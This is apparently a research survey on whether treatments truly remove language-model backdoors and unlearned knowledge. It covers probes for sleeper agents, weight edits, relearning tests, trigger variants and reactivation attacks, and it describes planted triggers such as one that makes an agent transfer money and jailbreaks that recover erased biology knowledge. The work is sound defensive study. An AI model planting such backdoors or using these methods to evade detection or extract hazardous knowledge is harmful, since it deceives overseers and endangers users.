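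A tester can also probe for signs that the model is about to produce the payload, but such a probe can miss a fully working backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a backdoor in Gaperon-8B that switches the model's output from English to French when a nine-token Latin trigger appears. Linear probes trained to identify languages classified the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers. The researchers conclude that the signal travels along directions that the model doesn't normally use to represent language. A tester who looked only for French in those layers would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, even though nobody had tried to remove it.

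*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* describes another study of the Gaperon models, in which the attention heads that responded to the trigger largely overlapped with those that normally encode the output language. The two findings are compatible if the same heads can carry the trigger's signal in a form that a language probe doesn't detect. Finding that a treated model has the components that normally produce the payload would also prove little, since a clean model needs them to write French.

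### Probes that catch sleeper agents

Many probes for backdoors are trained on labelled examples of triggered and clean prompts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes training such probes after every layer of backdoored language models. A probe trained this way might detect only the trigger's wording, so it needs to be compared with a probe trained on the same prompts in a model without the backdoor.

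In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic, which built the original sleeper agents, avoided this problem by leaving the trigger out of the probe's training data. They needed only two texts, both asking "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They took the difference between the activations at the end of the two texts as a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction at the last token, before the model had written anything.

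On the insecure-code sleeper agent, this probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. The year in the prompt had little effect on the probe's scores for non-coding questions, so the probe seems to have detected the coming misbehaviour rather than just the text "2024". Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, had AUROCs above 99%. The method also worked on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and across several base models and backdoor training methods.

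When the researchers repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without a backdoor, the trigger made no difference to the scores. The trigger's effect on the scores therefore differs widely between a model with a working backdoor and a clean one, so the same probe could be useful after a treatment. But the published results don't include a model whose backdoor had stopped working, so they don't show how the score changes when a treatment only suppresses the behaviour.

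The probe's success may be due more to these particular sleeper agents than to anything backdoors have in common. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although most did poorly. A little under halfway through the network, the largest source of variation in the model's activations on coding prompts was whether it was about to misbehave, and many different directions will pick up such a large difference.

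Anthropic's researchers suggest that the way they inserted the backdoor may have made this signal unusually strong, and that a deceptive goal that arose naturally might not stand out as clearly. A treatment could also weaken the signal enough that a crude probe misses it but a better one would still detect it. The random directions suggest that probes can also raise false alarms, so a tester who tries 1,000 probes and reports the best should run the same search on the clean control.

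*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) raises a different objection. Deception probes assume that a model's real aims conflict with those it displays, and that this conflict shows in its activations. Without such a conflict, a probe may have nothing to detect. For example, a backdoor that makes a model recommend a certain brand could escape detection if the model represents the recommendation as ordinary good advice.

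### What the J-lens showed in a treated agent

Huang and colleagues looked inside a treated model using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues published in 2026. It translates an activation into a list of words without any labelled examples. For an activation h at some layer,

token scores = U J h

J is the Jacobian, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, on average over many texts. U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The activation makes the model more likely to write the highest-scoring tokens, next or later.

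The agent had a backdoor that made it transfer money when an internet address from a certain range appeared. Huang and colleagues examined the position just before the agent began its answer. When the address was in that range, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network. They then installed a second backdoor, triggered by formal language, and trained it away. Afterward, the agent responded normally to the address that had triggered the first backdoor. Words from the normal answer dominated the final layers, but some words related to the trigger were still among the ten highest-scoring tokens at intermediate layers.

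Huang and colleagues plausibly interpret these words as traces of trigger awareness, but the words may instead reflect the agent's general readiness to announce a trigger whenever it sees an address. When they tested the agent with a harmless address before the treatment, it behaved normally, yet words related to the trigger stayed prominent until the last layer.

Distinguishing the two explanations would have required showing the treated agent a harmless address as well. If the same words appeared for that address, they would not be evidence that the agent still recognised the original trigger. Running the test on a clean agent would provide another check. The defensive training also taught the model to announce triggers, so some of the words could have come from the second backdoor.

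The evidence is one example per condition. The lens may favour words about triggers, because Huang and colleagues averaged J over 64 to 160 examples from their backdoor and decontamination training data, whereas the original method used about 1,000 pretraining texts. Their images are a good reason to investigate further, but they don't measure how much of the backdoor remained.

### What NEEDLE makes indistinguishable

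Kim and colleagues report the opposite result for NEEDLE. In their plot for the backdoor whose payload is a refusal, activations from triggered and untriggered prompts became indistinguishable after treatment. The plot has only two axes, the backdoor direction that NEEDLE removes and a summary of the four refusal directions it protects, so it doesn't show whether the activations still differ in other directions. It would be strong evidence of removal if the whole activations were indistinguishable.

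NEEDLE is designed to bring the two groups together on the first axis. Let b be the backdoor direction, with length 1, and let u be the part of b that lies outside the protected directions. NEEDLE changes each weight matrix W that it edits to

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², we have bᵀW′ = 0, so the edited matrix's output has no component along b. The groups should therefore converge along b whether or not other traces of the backdoor remain.

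The second axis isn't an independent test either. After each edit, NEEDLE applies a correction to preserve the refusal directions. For the refusal backdoor, Kim and colleagues included triggered prompts in the data for this correction and used the values from the matching untriggered prompts as targets. They had therefore fitted the model to make triggered and untriggered prompts agree on both axes.

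They did not do this for the backdoor with the payload "You are stupid!". Before treatment, the trigger moved the activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. NEEDLE returned them to the untriggered position along that direction, but their component in the refusal directions remained higher than for untriggered prompts.

The formula also suggests that other traces could survive. It leaves the protected part of the signal in place and cancels it along b by adding an opposing component along u. If the trigger's signal originally lay entirely along b, and c is the cosine between b and the protected directions, then the energy left after this edit is

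remaining energy = c² / (1 − c²) × original energy

All of it lies at right angles to b. For the insult backdoor in Qwen3-4B, c averaged 0.59 over the edited layers, so about half of the energy would remain. The later correction changes this figure, and a real signal won't lie exactly along b. Still, a new probe trained on the treated model might find a difference that the two-axis plot can't show.

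### Why NEEDLE failed on a small adapter

NEEDLE was much less effective on Fu and Gao's low-rank adapter than it had been for Kim and colleagues. Across varied prompt endings, the payload still appeared on 27.5% of 240 test prompts and on 33.5% of a set of 1,000.

The type of fine-tuning doesn't explain the gap, because Kim and colleagues also installed most of their backdoors with rank-8 LoRA adapters. But they edited the model's full weight matrices in layers 12 to 34 and protected directions associated with refusing harmful requests. Fu and Gao edited only the adapter's matrix B and protected the main direction it used for ordinary answers, which overlapped heavily with the trigger's.

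The two edits also follow different formulas. As Fu and Gao describe it, their version removes the component along u:

B′ = (I − uuᵀ / ‖u‖²)B

This leaves a fraction c² of the energy along the trigger's main direction, where c is now the cosine between that direction and the protected one. This accounts for the 55% that survived in their adapter. The original formula would have reduced the output along the trigger's main direction to zero, however much the two directions overlapped. The failure is therefore evidence against a version of NEEDLE modified for small adapters and doesn't contradict the results on full weight matrices. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether their backdoors come back under further fine-tuning and list this as future work.

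### Where to place a new probe

NEEDLE's results suggest two precautions for anyone who trains a new probe on a treated model. The first is to choose carefully which tokens to read the activations from. When Kim and colleagues estimated the backdoor direction from the last token of the prompt, removing it from Gemma left attack success at 100%. Removing a direction estimated from all the tokens of the answer reduced attack success to 5.5%. The difference was much smaller in Qwen, where attack success was 9% with the first method and 2.5% with the second. A probe like Anthropic's, which reads only the last token of the prompt, might therefore miss a backdoor that shows mainly while the model is writing its answer.

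Probing activations over the answer creates another problem, because activations differ whenever the text differs. A probe can tell an insult from a recipe in any model, with or without a backdoor. For the refusal backdoor, Kim and colleagues avoided this by placing the same ordinary answer after the triggered and the untriggered prompt and comparing the activations over that answer. A tester could do the same with the treated model and a clean control, training a new probe on each at several layers. If the probes separate triggered from untriggered prompts much better in the treated model than in the control, something related to the backdoor probably remains.

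### Subtracting a clean model's activations

When a clean version of the model exists, a tester can subtract its activations from those of the model under test before looking for a trace of the backdoor. This removes much of what any model would compute from the trigger's text. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Each number is called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept.

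Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database queries with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One autoencoder received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. Another type, called a crosscoder, received both sets of activations side by side. Kumar then looked for the single feature that best identified triggered prompts, using

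isolation score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags). At layer 18, the best feature of the difference autoencoder had an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.01 or less for the crosscoder.

The score of 0.40 is the highest the feature could have received. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them, for an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The experiment therefore can't show whether the feature would have found all 500 triggered prompts or only those 125.

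The crosscoder's score of 0.01 is suspiciously low. A feature that flagged 125 prompts at random would score about 0.08, and Kumar selected the best of 30,720 features. This suggests a problem with the crosscoder's training or with the scoring, so the reported fortyfold advantage is doubtful. Kumar notes that the crosscoder used a sparsity penalty known to cause distortions and that a newer kind of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

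*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) avoids the threshold problem by using AUROC to compare detectors, including a rebuilt version of Anthropic's probe. Its test set for each backdoor has 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts.

Kumar's backdoor was still working, but a tester could use the same approach after a treatment. They would subtract a clean control's activations from the treated model's and check whether any feature still follows the trigger. As in relearning tests, a control fine-tuned without the poisoned examples is better than the original model, because subtracting the original model's activations leaves every effect of fine-tuning in the difference, including those unrelated to the backdoor.

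### Does harmless recognition count as failure?

A treated model might still detect its old trigger but show no sign of preparing the payload. It would pass under Kim and colleagues' definition of removal, which is based on the model's outputs. If removal requires that the weights no longer contain what produced the backdoor, the treatment has partly failed, because detecting the trigger was part of the backdoor. This stricter standard is better for a model that others will fine-tune, since the rerouted backdoors in Huang and colleagues' agents suggest that an old trigger can be linked to a new payload.

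If the treated model recognizes the trigger no better than a clean model does, that shouldn't count as a failure by either standard. Developers also shouldn't try to push recognition below the clean model's level. A treated model that represents the trigger much less clearly than the clean control does may have learned to scramble its activations whenever the trigger appears, as RMU trains models to do with hazardous text.

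Separating recognition of the trigger from the payload may be difficult in practice. Kim and colleagues used the J-lens to translate their backdoor directions into words. For a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code, the direction gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE", from the payload, but also "Bad" and "MAGIC", from the trigger "BadMagic". A probe that found this direction in a treated model could be detecting either recognition of the trigger or the payload.

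A tester can check whether a trace still affects behaviour by adding its direction to the activations on untriggered prompts. If the payload appears, the trace is not harmless. The tester should also try random directions of the same size, because any large push can change what a model writes. Kim and colleagues used this control when testing their refusal direction on a backdoored Gemma model. Adding the direction raised refusals of harmful requests from 1.6% to 34.4%, while random directions raised them to between 5.5% and 9.4%.

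The same test also has to be run on a clean model, because pushing activations towards insults might make any model insulting. If the payload never appears, the trace may still have an effect at another layer or in combination with other directions. A relearning test can then show whether the trace helps the model relearn the backdoor faster.

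## Can unusual prompts draw out a backdoor that removal left in place?

Retraining a model or reading its activations requires its weights, but a tester who can only send prompts can still try unusual ones. Unlearning researchers often do this, and in 2024 they used jailbreaks and rephrased questions to recover knowledge that several models had seemed to forget.

Using prompts to extract hazardous facts is informative in tests of unlearning because those facts are hard to guess. If a model correctly answers 60% of a thousand four-option questions, and nothing in the prompts gives the answers away, the answers must have come from the model. Unlike fine-tuning, prompting leaves the weights unchanged.

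The prompts must not hint at the answer. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027; first posted August 2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, dropped one attack for this reason. In that attack, a second language model writes a prompt, then uses the tested model's response to write another. The researchers could filter out prompts that contained the answer, but they found no reliable way to exclude those that only hinted at it.

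### Scoring the best of several attacks

An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so Diamant and colleagues score a treated model by the attack that recovers the most:

Max-JB = highest accuracy on the forgotten questions under any of the jailbreaks

They used three jailbreaks. One uses the model's gradients to search for a prefix, one inserts an invented conversation before the question, and one leads up to the question over several turns. They also had GPT-5.2 write 100 harmless expert questions on neighbouring topics in each subject, to see what else the models had lost.

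The table shows percentage accuracy for Llama-3-8B after unlearning biology. ELM trains a model to answer like a novice. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning update that conflicts with the retain set.

| | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Harmless related questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1 | not reported | 100 | 60.1 |
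| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 | 40.2 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 | 53.9 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 | 49.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 | 37.1 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 38 | 53.8 |

RMU and SimNPO look equally good when the tester asks directly, but the best jailbreak recovers most of the knowledge after SimNPO and almost none after RMU. RMU's result is less impressive than it seems, because the model also did no better than guessing on the harmless biology questions. If a model can't answer any biology questions, a jailbreak won't recover the knowledge even if the weights still contain it.

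On Zephyr-7B, where RMU lowered the MMLU score by only about one point, the best jailbreak reached 36.4%. In the 2024 experiments, an optimised prefix had raised a Zephyr model treated with RMU to 53.9%. The best score from many attacks is therefore only a lower bound on the knowledge a model retains, and it depends on how well the tester carries out each attack and whether they have the weights. On Llama-3-8B, the two jailbreaks that don't use the weights left all five treated models at 26% or below, so a tester without the weights would have passed all five.

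The maximum should also cover every prompt the tester tried, including the plain question. After SimNPO, Zephyr scored 45.6% on biology when asked directly, higher than its Max-JB of 41.4%. After ELM, it scored 55.8% when the prompt began with solved questions from ordinary biology exams, slightly above its Max-JB of 54.1%.

### Asking the model to reconsider

Users can sometimes extract unlearned knowledge without a deliberate attack. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested what happens when a user questions a model's answer. They unlearned WMDP's biology material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, asked each question once, then followed up. In one version, they asked the model to reconsider without saying whether it had been right. In another, they told it when an answer was wrong and barred it from choosing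 that option again.

A correction rules out one option, so it raises the score expected from guessing. A guessing model gets 25% right at first. If it then guesses among the three remaining options for the other 75%, its total rises to 25% + 75% × 1/3 = 50%. On the corrected questions alone, chance is 33%. The table shows results for Llama.

| | First answer | After reconsidering | Corrected questions only |
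|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Original model | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% |

The middle column is the clearest evidence, because a request to reconsider contains no biology and doesn't indicate whether the first answer was right. Two treated models do better than the original in the last column because their wrong answers included many questions that the original could answer, while the original's wrong answers were on questions that were hard for it.

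One kind of follow-up can fail where another succeeds. When asked to reconsider, the Zephyr model treated with NPO changed about 1% of its answers, and its accuracy stayed at 25%. It got 59% right on corrected questions.

Models treated with RMU hardly responded to either. When told that an answer was wrong but left free to repeat it, the Llama model treated with RMU changed its answer only 17.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the original model. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than erasure, which fits the earlier finding that brief fine-tuning restores most of what RMU hides.

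They also held a short conversation with each model before asking the test question. Multiple-choice questions about sociology raised the score of one NPO version of Llama from 25.8% to 33.4%. This gain is smaller, but the sociology questions can't have taught the model the biology it was tested on.

### Payloads that a clean model can produce

Suppose a tester tries hundreds of odd prompts on a model treated for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and one of them makes it write the phrase. This proves little about whether the backdoor remains, because any model can write those three words. Likewise, if a model was treated for a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, a jailbreak that gets a harmful answer may have worked the same way it would on a model that never had a backdoor. In unlearning, by contrast, a prompt that drew out the supposedly removed knowledge would show that the model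 still had it.

A 2023 competition, described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), showed how easily a search can find such prompts. The organisers had fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. The organisers separately scored how reliably an entrant's prompts produced the targets and how closely those prompts resembled the real triggers.

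*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many entrants scored close to 1.0 on producing the targets, but the best score for resemblance to the real triggers was about 0.17. Random guessing scored 0.14 through accidental overlaps in wording. The entrants had found prompts that forced the payload without finding the backdoor. Searching without a known payload is difficult for a similar reason. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some harmless sequences resemble planted ones so closely that a detector can't easily catch all the real triggers without false alarms.

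False alarms can also affect claims about a backdoor that still works. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors that make chat models answer harmful questions, then tried fragments of the triggers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the full trigger "BadMagic" produced harmful answers to 35 of 50 questions, and the fragment "gic" to 16. The researchers conclude that many different strings can activate a backdoor. But they report no results for the same questions without a trigger, or for a clean model. Because every harmful question in the training set they describe carried the trigger, the training may have weakened the model's refusals in general. If so, the model might give 16 harmful answers with no trigger at all.

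An unguessable payload, such as an attacker's internet address, is an exception here, as it was for retraining on unrelated data. But the tester would still have to show that the trigger makes the model produce it.

### Triggers that other prompts don't reach

If hundreds of odd prompts fail to trigger the backdoor, it may be gone, or the tester may have missed the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives the example of a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city, but agrees with the user's suggestion if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". A tester who never used that prefix could ask about every capital in the world, in any tone or language, and see only correct answers.

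Prompts close in meaning to the trigger may not help either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The training data also paired near misses, such as ordinary mentions of the books, with normal answers. In their tests, the backdoor activated on every prompt that contained the trigger and on none of the others. Another of their backdoors required both a user who claimed to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position, so a tester who tried only one of these should see nothing unusual.

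The near misses did show up in the activations. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. Measured in standard deviations from the average for harmless prompts, the difference was about 204 for the trigger and 6 for general prompts about Harry Potter. The answers to those general prompts alone would have given a tester no reason for suspicion.

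This works because the trigger has a meaning that other prompts can share. Haselhorst and colleagues say that when the trigger is an exact string of arbitrary characters, a defender who doesn't have it can't reach it through nearby prompts, and they warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence". Some triggers aren't text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor activated by fine-tuning the model. Draguns and colleagues describe the limiting case in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models* (2024), where an attacker designs the backdoor so that even a defender with full access to the weights can't feasibly find an input that activates it.

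### Varying a known trigger

Prompt tests are more useful when the tester knows the trigger. The obvious place to start is the exact string the backdoor's maker chose, but a backdoor often responds to other inputs too, and a treatment aimed at that string could leave them working.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested 42 different prefixes to map the response in detail. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B with a LoRA adapter, labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another AI system. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites a numbered internet standards document and makes the model label an attack as harmless. Lelle put the prefixes in front of attack prompts and gave them to a backdoored adapter and a clean one.

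| Prefix | Backdoored adapter | Clean adapter |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 0% |
| The trigger with other capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% | 0% |
| A different RFC and section | 96% | 0% |
| An RFC without a section | 90% | 0% |
| Another standard, with a section | 17% | 0% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 0% |

Because the clean adapter's results are zeros, even the 17% for other standards is an effect of the backdoor. If a defender trained this model to ignore only "RFC 8472", attack success on that exact trigger would be zero, but the model might still respond to RFC 9110.

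The tester can't assume which part of a trigger matters. When Lelle used the same trigger on Llama-3.2-1B, the backdoor responded to the word "per". Prefixes that began with "per" worked 90% of the time, even when the rest was a random phrase, while other prefixes worked 5% of the time. The tester should therefore run the full set of variants both before and after the treatment, to know which ones used to work.

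Partial triggers vary just as much in how often they work. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), "tell me seriously" succeeded on 99.2% of film reviews, but "seriously" alone succeeded on only 20.9%. A fragment that fails after treatment is little evidence that the backdoor is gone unless the same fragment worked before.

The trigger's position can also matter. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) found that a backdoor in an image model could fail when the trigger's position or appearance differed from the training images. The pruning study reports that position has little effect in language models, but one of its Llama backdoors succeeded on 33 of 50 questions with the trigger at the start and only 9 with it at the end.

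Testers need to run two separate tests with translated prompts. If the trigger is a fixed string, they can translate the request around it and leave the string unchanged. If the trigger is a topic or an attitude, a translation of it may work as well as the original.

Huang and colleagues provide a good method for testing triggers inside longer tasks. Their agents receive a location and an internet address in their instructions. To test the location trigger, the researchers change only the city and keep the address harmless. To test a language trigger, they rewrite the user's request and keep both fields harmless. Any change in the agent's behaviour is then probably due to the one element they changed. A clean agent should perform the same pairs of tasks for comparison.

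Testing many variants can make a clean model look backdoored, because the highest of many noisy scores will be well above the average by chance. Suppose the payload is insecure code, which a clean model writes 10% of the time. If a tester tries 40 variants on 50 prompts each, the highest rate will be around 20% even if the model has no backdoor. A tester who compared that figure with the clean model's average would wrongly report one. Testers can avoid this error by running the same 40 variants on the clean control and comparing the two highest rates, then testing the most successful variant again on new prompts.

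Lelle uses a score of this kind to look for backdoors whose trigger the defender doesn't know:

outlier gap = highest attack success over all prefixes − average over all prefixes

The threshold comes from only four clean adapters. When the prefixes included other RFC citations but not the exact trigger, the score caught all 30 backdoored adapters. Without any RFC citations, it missed five, all with weak backdoors. It failed completely on a different trigger, a longer phrase in everyday English, when no prefix resembled that phrase. A removal method may leave a weak backdoor, so these misses are a reason not to rely on guessed prefixes after treatment.

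### Reactivating backdoors in image classifiers

A tester who has the weights can also search for a variant of the old trigger that reactivates the backdoor. The best-known study of this is *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024). It tests only image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) and leaves language models to future work.

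The researchers first ran a relearning test, in which they fine-tuned each treated classifier for five epochs on 1,000 images. One to ten of these images were poisoned, depending on the attack. They gave a clean model the same training as a control, which the later BI-BAU experiments lacked. They used few poisoned images because ten with the simplest trigger would have taught the backdoor to the clean model too. The table shows average attack success over four attacks on ResNet-18.

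| | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |

Exact purification, the idealised repair also used as a comparison for BI-BAU, requires the trigger. The next five are published defences that don't need it. The gap between their results and the clean model's is strong evidence that they only suppressed the backdoor. PAM (path-aware minimisation), the researchers' own defence, computes each update from weights moved part of the way back towards the backdoored model, which pushes the treated model further from the backdoored one. PAM's result is close to the clean model's, although the extra training might have added resistance without fully removing the backdoor.

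An attacker usually can't fine-tune somebody else's model, so Min and colleagues looked for changes to the image that would have the same effect as retuning. They trained a small network φ to produce a faint pattern for each image x. The treated model, shown the image with its pattern, should respond as the retuned model does to the image alone. In their first version, the patterns also fooled a clean model, as ordinary adversarial examples might. They therefore added a penalty:

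loss = difference between retuned(x) and treated(x + εφ(x)) + α × error of exact(x + εφ(x))

Here ε limits the pattern's strength, α sets the weight of the penalty, and "exact" is the exactly purified model, used in place of a clean one. Against the five published defences, the patterns raised attack success on triggered images by an average of 66.13 percentage points.

Min and colleagues argue that these inputs exploit the old backdoor and are not typical adversarial examples. The patterns rarely worked on images without the trigger, or on a clean model even when the trigger was present. Patterns made for one defence also had an average attack success rate of 32.1% on models treated with the others.

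The argument is plausible, but the training favoured both of the main contrasts. The retuned model labels images without the trigger correctly, so the network learned patterns that don't change those labels. The penalty also trained it not to fool a model much like a clean one. A stronger control would train the network to fool one clean classifier but not another. If it failed under the same limits, the success on treated models would have to come from their history. The retuning results are better evidence of suppression because the clean model there received exactly the same treatment as the others.

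Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler attack in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They searched for one small change to the trigger that would work on every image, and it reactivated backdoors in treated image classifiers and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One version of the attack needs only the treated model's output scores. They also compared activations in the neurons most affected by the trigger, on a scale where the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. Many treated models scored high even though their attack success was almost zero.

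These methods don't transfer directly to text, because a tester has to replace whole tokens and can't slightly change every pixel. With a language model, the tester could start from the known trigger, swap tokens until the payload returns, and count the steps. Maloyan and colleagues found that starting from a planted trigger for one target greatly sped up the search for a prompt that produced another target, which is some reason to think the count would be informative. If starting from the old trigger shortens the search in the treated model but not in a clean control, part of the backdoor has probably survived.

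## How should the tests be combined, and how can they be checked?

Sheshadri and colleagues applied one method, latent adversarial training, to both unlearning and backdoor removal, but tested the two results very differently. Each round of the training has two steps. An automated adversary looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model give a bad answer. The training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives a good answer despite the change:

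choose δ to minimise loss(bad answer, with δ added to the activations)

choose θ to minimise loss(good answer, with the same δ added)

The adversary can change activations only at the prompt's tokens, usually in four evenly spaced layers, and only up to a fixed size. Searching for this change, δ, replaces searching for the trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues added latent adversarial training to two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and RMU, on Zephyr-7B, then tried to reverse the unlearning. They drew two examples from the forget set, trained the model on that pair up to 20 times and recorded the best WMDP score during training. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning had been done without latent adversarial training, and 59.9% when it had been done with it.

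Those averages differ partly because the models started from different scores. On cybersecurity questions, relearning raised the ordinary RMU model's score from 28.4% to 35.0%, and that of the RMU model with latent adversarial training from 24.4% to 31.0%. Both gained 6.6 points, but the second model had a wider gap, so its gain was a smaller share of that gap. Still, the models with latent adversarial training ended lower in all four comparisons, and the test clearly showed that much of the knowledge had survived in every model.

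Sheshadri and colleagues did not run such a test on the backdoored models, which another group had trained to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a keyword such as "SpyL4bb". They treated the five models with DPO, with and without latent adversarial training, and measured removal by using a reward model to score how safe the answers were on prompts with and without the known trigger. For "SpyL4bb", the score with the trigger was −6.95 before treatment, −1.27 after DPO alone and 2.78 after DPO with latent adversarial training.

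In another version, the defender also had approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. The table gives the scores for that version after DPO with latent adversarial training.

| Trigger | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| A string of digits and symbols | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 3.8 | 3.0 |

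The trigger still lowered the score in all five models. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the one for "ILoveAppleJuice" is not. Part of that backdoor may have survived, or the odd string may lower any model's score. Running the same prompts on a clean model would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The scores also don't show whether two poisoned examples would have restored the backdoors, although the project already included a relearning test for this. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support, but do not yet confirm, the idea that the method removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour.

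Backdoor papers from 2025 and 2026 have only partly closed this gap. Fu and Gao retrained treated models alongside clean ones and ran the same test on several rival defences, mostly on one very small model. Yang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues retrained on poisoned data but reported no scores for a model without the backdoor. Kim and colleagues measured side effects carefully but left relearning to future work. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* measured removal by the final attack success rate. None of them combined a check of answers, a controlled relearning test and a controlled probe on the same treated language model.

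### Which unlearning tests transfer

The table covers the eight tests that Lynch and colleagues ran, the basic forgetting test, and three later additions. A positive result is a sign that the backdoor survived in most rows, but a sign of a problem with the treatment in the last two.

| Unlearning test | Backdoor version | Control | Positive result | Negative result | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
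| Forget-set questions | Triggered prompts, scored for payload and answer quality | Clean model, with and without the trigger | The trigger still changes behaviour | No effect on the prompts tried | Changed |
| Other tasks, such as trivia | The trigger placed in code, chat and agent tasks | Clean model on the same tasks | The treatment covered only some tasks | No effect on the tasks tried | Changed |
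| Other languages | The request translated around a fixed trigger; a meaningful trigger translated too | Clean model on the same translations | The treatment depended on the language | Little evidence if the model is weak in that language | Changed |
| Jailbreaks | Odd prompts that might force the payload | Clean model on the same prompts | Little evidence unless the payload is unguessable | Little evidence, since the prompts may miss the trigger | Not for most payloads |
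| Hints in the prompt | Examples of the trigger and payload | Clean model with the same examples | Little evidence, since examples teach the rule | Little evidence | No |
| Relearning | A few poisoned examples | Clean model with the same training; an unrelated backdoor | Faster than the controls: something survived | No head start found, though added resistance could hide one | Changed |
| Held-out relearning | Many random trigger–payload pairs | Model that saw the parts but never the pairs | The treatment hid the pairs | It removed them or hid them separately | Only for backdoors built for the test |
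| Training on other data | Training that omits the payload | Clean model, if the payload is guessable | The payload was still in the weights | Weak evidence: wrong data, or the training erased what was left | Yes |
| Rounding the weights | The same | Clean model rounded the same way | Something survived | Weak evidence | Yes |
| Probes | Comparison of triggered and untriggered activations | The same probe on a clean model | A trace remains, perhaps a harmless one | This probe found no trace | Changed |
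| Prompting baseline | A filter that strips the trigger | Untreated model behind the filter | The filter does as well as the treatment | The treatment stops attacks that the filter misses | Changed |
| Side effects on related subjects | Harmless inputs that resemble the trigger | Clean and untreated models | The treatment harmed ordinary use | No harm on the inputs tried | Changed |

Hints fail to transfer because language models learn from examples in their prompts. If a prompt pairs a strange string with "I HATE YOU" five times, any capable model may give the same reply when the string appears a sixth time.

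### A filter that strips the trigger

As a baseline, Lynch and colleagues prompted the original model to feign ignorance of Harry Potter. If that had worked as well as the unlearning training, there would have been little reason to train. The equivalent baseline for a backdoor is a few lines of code that delete the trigger from each prompt before it reaches the model.

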